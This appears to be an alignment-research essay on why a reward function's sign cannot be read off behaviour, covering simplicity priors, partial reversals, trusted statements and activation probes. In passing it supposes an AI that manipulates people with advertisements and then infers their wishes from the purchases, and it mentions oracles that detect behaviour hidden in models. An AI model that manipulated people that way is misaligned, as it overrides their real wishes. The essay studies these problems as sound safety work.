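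McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that every deterministic policy has an interpretation like the third, under which it is the only optimal policy. They add that a policy with any randomness is never the only optimal one. Systems with such policies still have at least a trivial interpretation.

Each of these interpretations makes the agent optimal, so none of them describes a minimiser. The sign of the reward function is still undetermined, because the theorist can reverse the goal and the beliefs together, as in the example of the red and green lights.

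Following the agent over time does not remove the ambiguity either. McGregor and colleagues prove that a valid interpretation stays valid as the agent acts, if the theorist updates the attributed beliefs by Bayes' rule, modified to assume at each step that the agent has not yet succeeded. This assumption makes sense because an agent that has already succeeded has nothing left to gain, so only the possibilities in which it has not succeeded should affect what it does next. Each interpretation of the doors stays valid through all ten rounds.

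McGregor and colleagues count this variety as a strength of their approach, but concede that it doesn't yet offer a way to say which interpretation is better or more natural. They doubt that it will often be useful to explain a real agent's behavior by saying it believes it must act exactly as it does, and they suspect that limits on memory and computation will provide a criterion for choosing between interpretations. Such limits might exclude the third interpretation at the doors. It is harder to see how they would separate the first two, which require equally little memory and computation.

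*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because goals can be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. A helper that mistook one of these goals for another might bring the wrong cheese, whereas a helper that mistook the mouse's reward function for its negation would take the cheese away.

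### How far one trusted statement reaches

An observer who can't determine the sign by inspecting the agent could learn it from a trusted source. If the source says that the agent prefers A to B, as R implies, that rules out −R whichever programming language the observer uses. Even a source that is right only 99.9% of the time would multiply the odds for R by 999. An observer whose language favoured −R by eight bits, or 256 to 1, would then end up at about 3.9 to 1 for R.

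The reason to trust a statement about what the agent wants has to come from outside the agent's behaviour. If the agent announces "I want A", the announcement is another action, and an agent that minimises −R would make it too. The observer has to assume that the agent is sincere and knows what it wants, which is a normative assumption.

One statement also covers less than it seems to. Let σ be any pattern that assigns +1 or −1 to each situation, and let σR be the reward function that keeps R where σ is +1 and negates it where σ is −1. Define a planner that applies σ to whatever reward function it receives and then does what p would do:

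p_σ(R′) = p(σR′).

Applied to σR, this planner applies the pattern a second time, and the two cancel out:

p_σ(σR) = p(σσR) = p(R) = π.

The pair (p_σ, σR) therefore explains the behaviour exactly as well as (p, R). If σ is −1 everywhere, σR is the full negation, and any other pattern containing a −1 gives a partial negation. Ten rounds at the doors give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. A trusted statement that the agent prefers A in round seven fixes the sign in that round and leaves 512 patterns for the other nine. A helper that chose the worst of these would take A in round seven and B in every other round, with a regret of 18 out of 20.

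A simplicity prior helps more here than it did with the overall sign. Going from (p, R) to (p_σ, σR) adds at most the length of a program for σ, plus a few bits to apply it. For a random-looking pattern over a thousand situations, that program takes about a thousand bits, so a program-length prior will usually give the pattern almost no weight. The prior does not rule out simple patterns, because their programs are short.

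To see the effect at the doors, suppose that the sign changes from one round to the next with probability 1/16, so that each change costs four bits. The best a helper can expect then depends on what else the observer assumes:

| The observer's assumptions | Sign patterns left | Highest total the helper can expect |
|---|---|---|
| All patterns equally likely, no statement | 1,024 | 0 |
| All patterns equally likely, trusted statement about round seven | 512 | 1 |
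| Each change of sign costs four bits, same statement | 512, with unequal weights | 7.2 |
| The agent wants the same thing in every round, same statement | 1 | 10 |

In the third row, the statement about round seven is also evidence about rounds six and eight, and weaker evidence about rounds further away, so the helper takes A in every round. Without any statement, the same prior would leave the helper indifferent, because a pattern and its opposite have the same number of changes.

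But some simple patterns are also harmful. "Reversed after round five" takes only a few bits to describe, and so might "reversed whenever the person is tired". A statement about what someone wants at breakfast doesn't exclude a reversal at night. The observer can at least choose which statements to ask for. If the sign changes at most once in ten rounds, there are 20 possible patterns, and being told that the agent prefers A in the first round and in the last is enough to rule out all but the right one. With no limit on the changes, it would take ten statements instead of two.

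Partial reversals are easy to imagine in people. In the comments on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, one reader described somebody who drinks a lot of coffee. An AI might infer that this person would rather drink less but can't wake up without it. The reader then imagined an AI that infers that people want heroin and are mistaken not to try it, because anyone who tried it would behave as if they wanted it. Both inferences keep most of a person's wishes intact and reverse the sign in one part of life. The behaviour supports both equally, though most people would call the first perceptive and the second dangerous.

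### Assumptions that people share

A broader normative assumption can replace many individual statements. One reader of Armstrong's essay on assigning values to humans proposed scoring each planner-reward pair by how well it predicts behaviour, minus a penalty for complexity, plus the reward that the pair's reward function assigns to what the person did. In the doors example, this last term is +10 for R and −10 for −R, so the score favours R if the term has enough weight.

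Another commenter warned that rules like this will be wrong somewhere. Suppose our actions have effects we don't yet understand, which make a dystopian future more likely than random actions would. An AI that assumed we do better than chance at getting what we want would infer that we want the dystopia.

*Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes Armstrong's plan for a more gradual approach. The plan starts by collecting "partial preferences", simple judgements that A is better than B, each with the mental model the person was using at the time. It then sorts these judgements into levels, works down from the top, and combines them into one utility function. The plan needs many judgements because one made in a particular context may not hold in others.

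The helper may also change what people say and do. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from the resulting purchases that they like the products. Suppose such a system gets the agent at the doors to switch to B. The agent may have wanted A before and want B now, or it may have wanted A all along and had its choices overridden by the system. Both explanations fit the agent's behaviour, so the observer can use a statement made before the manipulation to settle the sign afterwards only by assuming that the agent's wishes haven't changed.

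People often agree about what somebody wants and whether a particular choice was a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann reason that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. Armstrong calls the source of these assumptions an "empathy machine", which evolved to model other people as being like ourselves. It makes some complex explanations easy for us. For example, "Thor is angry" once seemed a natural explanation of lightning, though a program for an angry god would be far longer than one for electromagnetism.

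Armstrong writes that an AI without this machinery could predict people perfectly and still "conclude that humans are fully rational", and that this conclusion would not be wrong. He thinks the task is to give the AI people's way of dividing behaviour into wishes and mistakes.

People only partly share that way of dividing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and a study in which people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, with some changing their minds after hearing an argument for one side. The order of questions also affects how people report their own values. These findings count against a single, fixed human standard for every situation, but they don't show that people disagree about whether others generally pursue what they want. The overall sign of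 the reward depends only on that.

### Goals read from a network's activations

Researchers have recently tried to find the goals of neural networks by inspecting their activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs. They often train a probe, a small model that predicts some property from these numbers. Rajcic and Søgaard describe the general method as starting from common examples of goal-directed systems and hoping that the probe generalises. The examples supply the sign that distinguishes a reward function from its negation.

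*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) trains a probe on pairs of answers, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". It subtracts the activations for the rejected answer from those for the chosen one, then labels the difference 1 and the negative of that difference 0. Training with the two labels swapped would produce the same probe with every weight negated, and it would be just as accurate.

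The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a proof that any language model trained to predict the next word already contains a reward function. One can compute this function without labels, from the model's scores for possible next words. The proof assumes that the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations, so whatever writers tended to write counts as good. The calculation uses the soft Bellman equation, so the sign of the reward again depends on β being positive.

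Other researchers study agents whose goals they already know. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found plans in the activations of an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and changed the agent's behaviour by intervening on them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* used probes to decode an agent's planned moves, its distance from the goal and a rough map of its grid world, but the researchers had chosen the goal and told the agent to reach it. A decoded plan shows where an agent intends to go but, like the agent's behaviour, doesn't settle whether the agent has a given reward function or its negation.

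An observer could also ask in words what a model wants. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models to answer questions about another model's activations. After training on simple tasks, the oracles could recover behaviour that other researchers had hidden in the models being studied. An oracle's answer about what a model wants would distinguish a reward function from its negation, presumably because the oracle had learned the word "wants" from human writing. It would then have learned the shared human assumption along with the language.

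In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to find an internal measure of preference. They repeatedly offered language models a choice between two tasks, then gave each task a utility score that best explained the choices. They trained a probe to predict these scores from the models' activations. On tasks not used in training, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 for one model and 0.94 for the other.

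The probe's weights form a direction in the space of activations, which Gilg and colleagues call the preference vector. They added this vector to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. At the strongest setting, one of the models chose the boosted task about 99% of the time, compared with about 1% when they reversed the vector, so the vector affects the choice. But its sign comes from the decision to score chosen tasks higher. With the opposite convention, the vector would point the other way, predict equally well, and measure how much the model dislikes each task.

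The experiment is more informative about partial negations. Gilg and colleagues instructed the model to play an "evil" character whose preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the default assistant's. The probe, trained only on the assistant's choices, rated harmless tasks 4.52 points above harmful ones for the assistant, but rated harmful tasks 1.15 points higher for the evil character. A similar probe that used a separate model's encoding of the same text did not reverse its ranking. When the researchers steered the model with the assistant's vector under six characters, the share of boosted tasks it chose rose from about 5% to 95% on average.

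If an agent uses one internal direction to compare its options in every situation, an observer who knows its sign in one situation can apply it in the rest. At the doors, this would reduce the 1,024 patterns to two, and one trusted statement would be enough to choose between them. The observer would have to assume that the direction means the same thing everywhere, which a determined sceptic could deny. That assumption also has to hold well enough in practice, and the assistant's probe predicted the evil character's preferences with a correlation of only 0.24. Gilg and colleagues found that each probe's predictions are biased towards the preferences of the character it was trained on.
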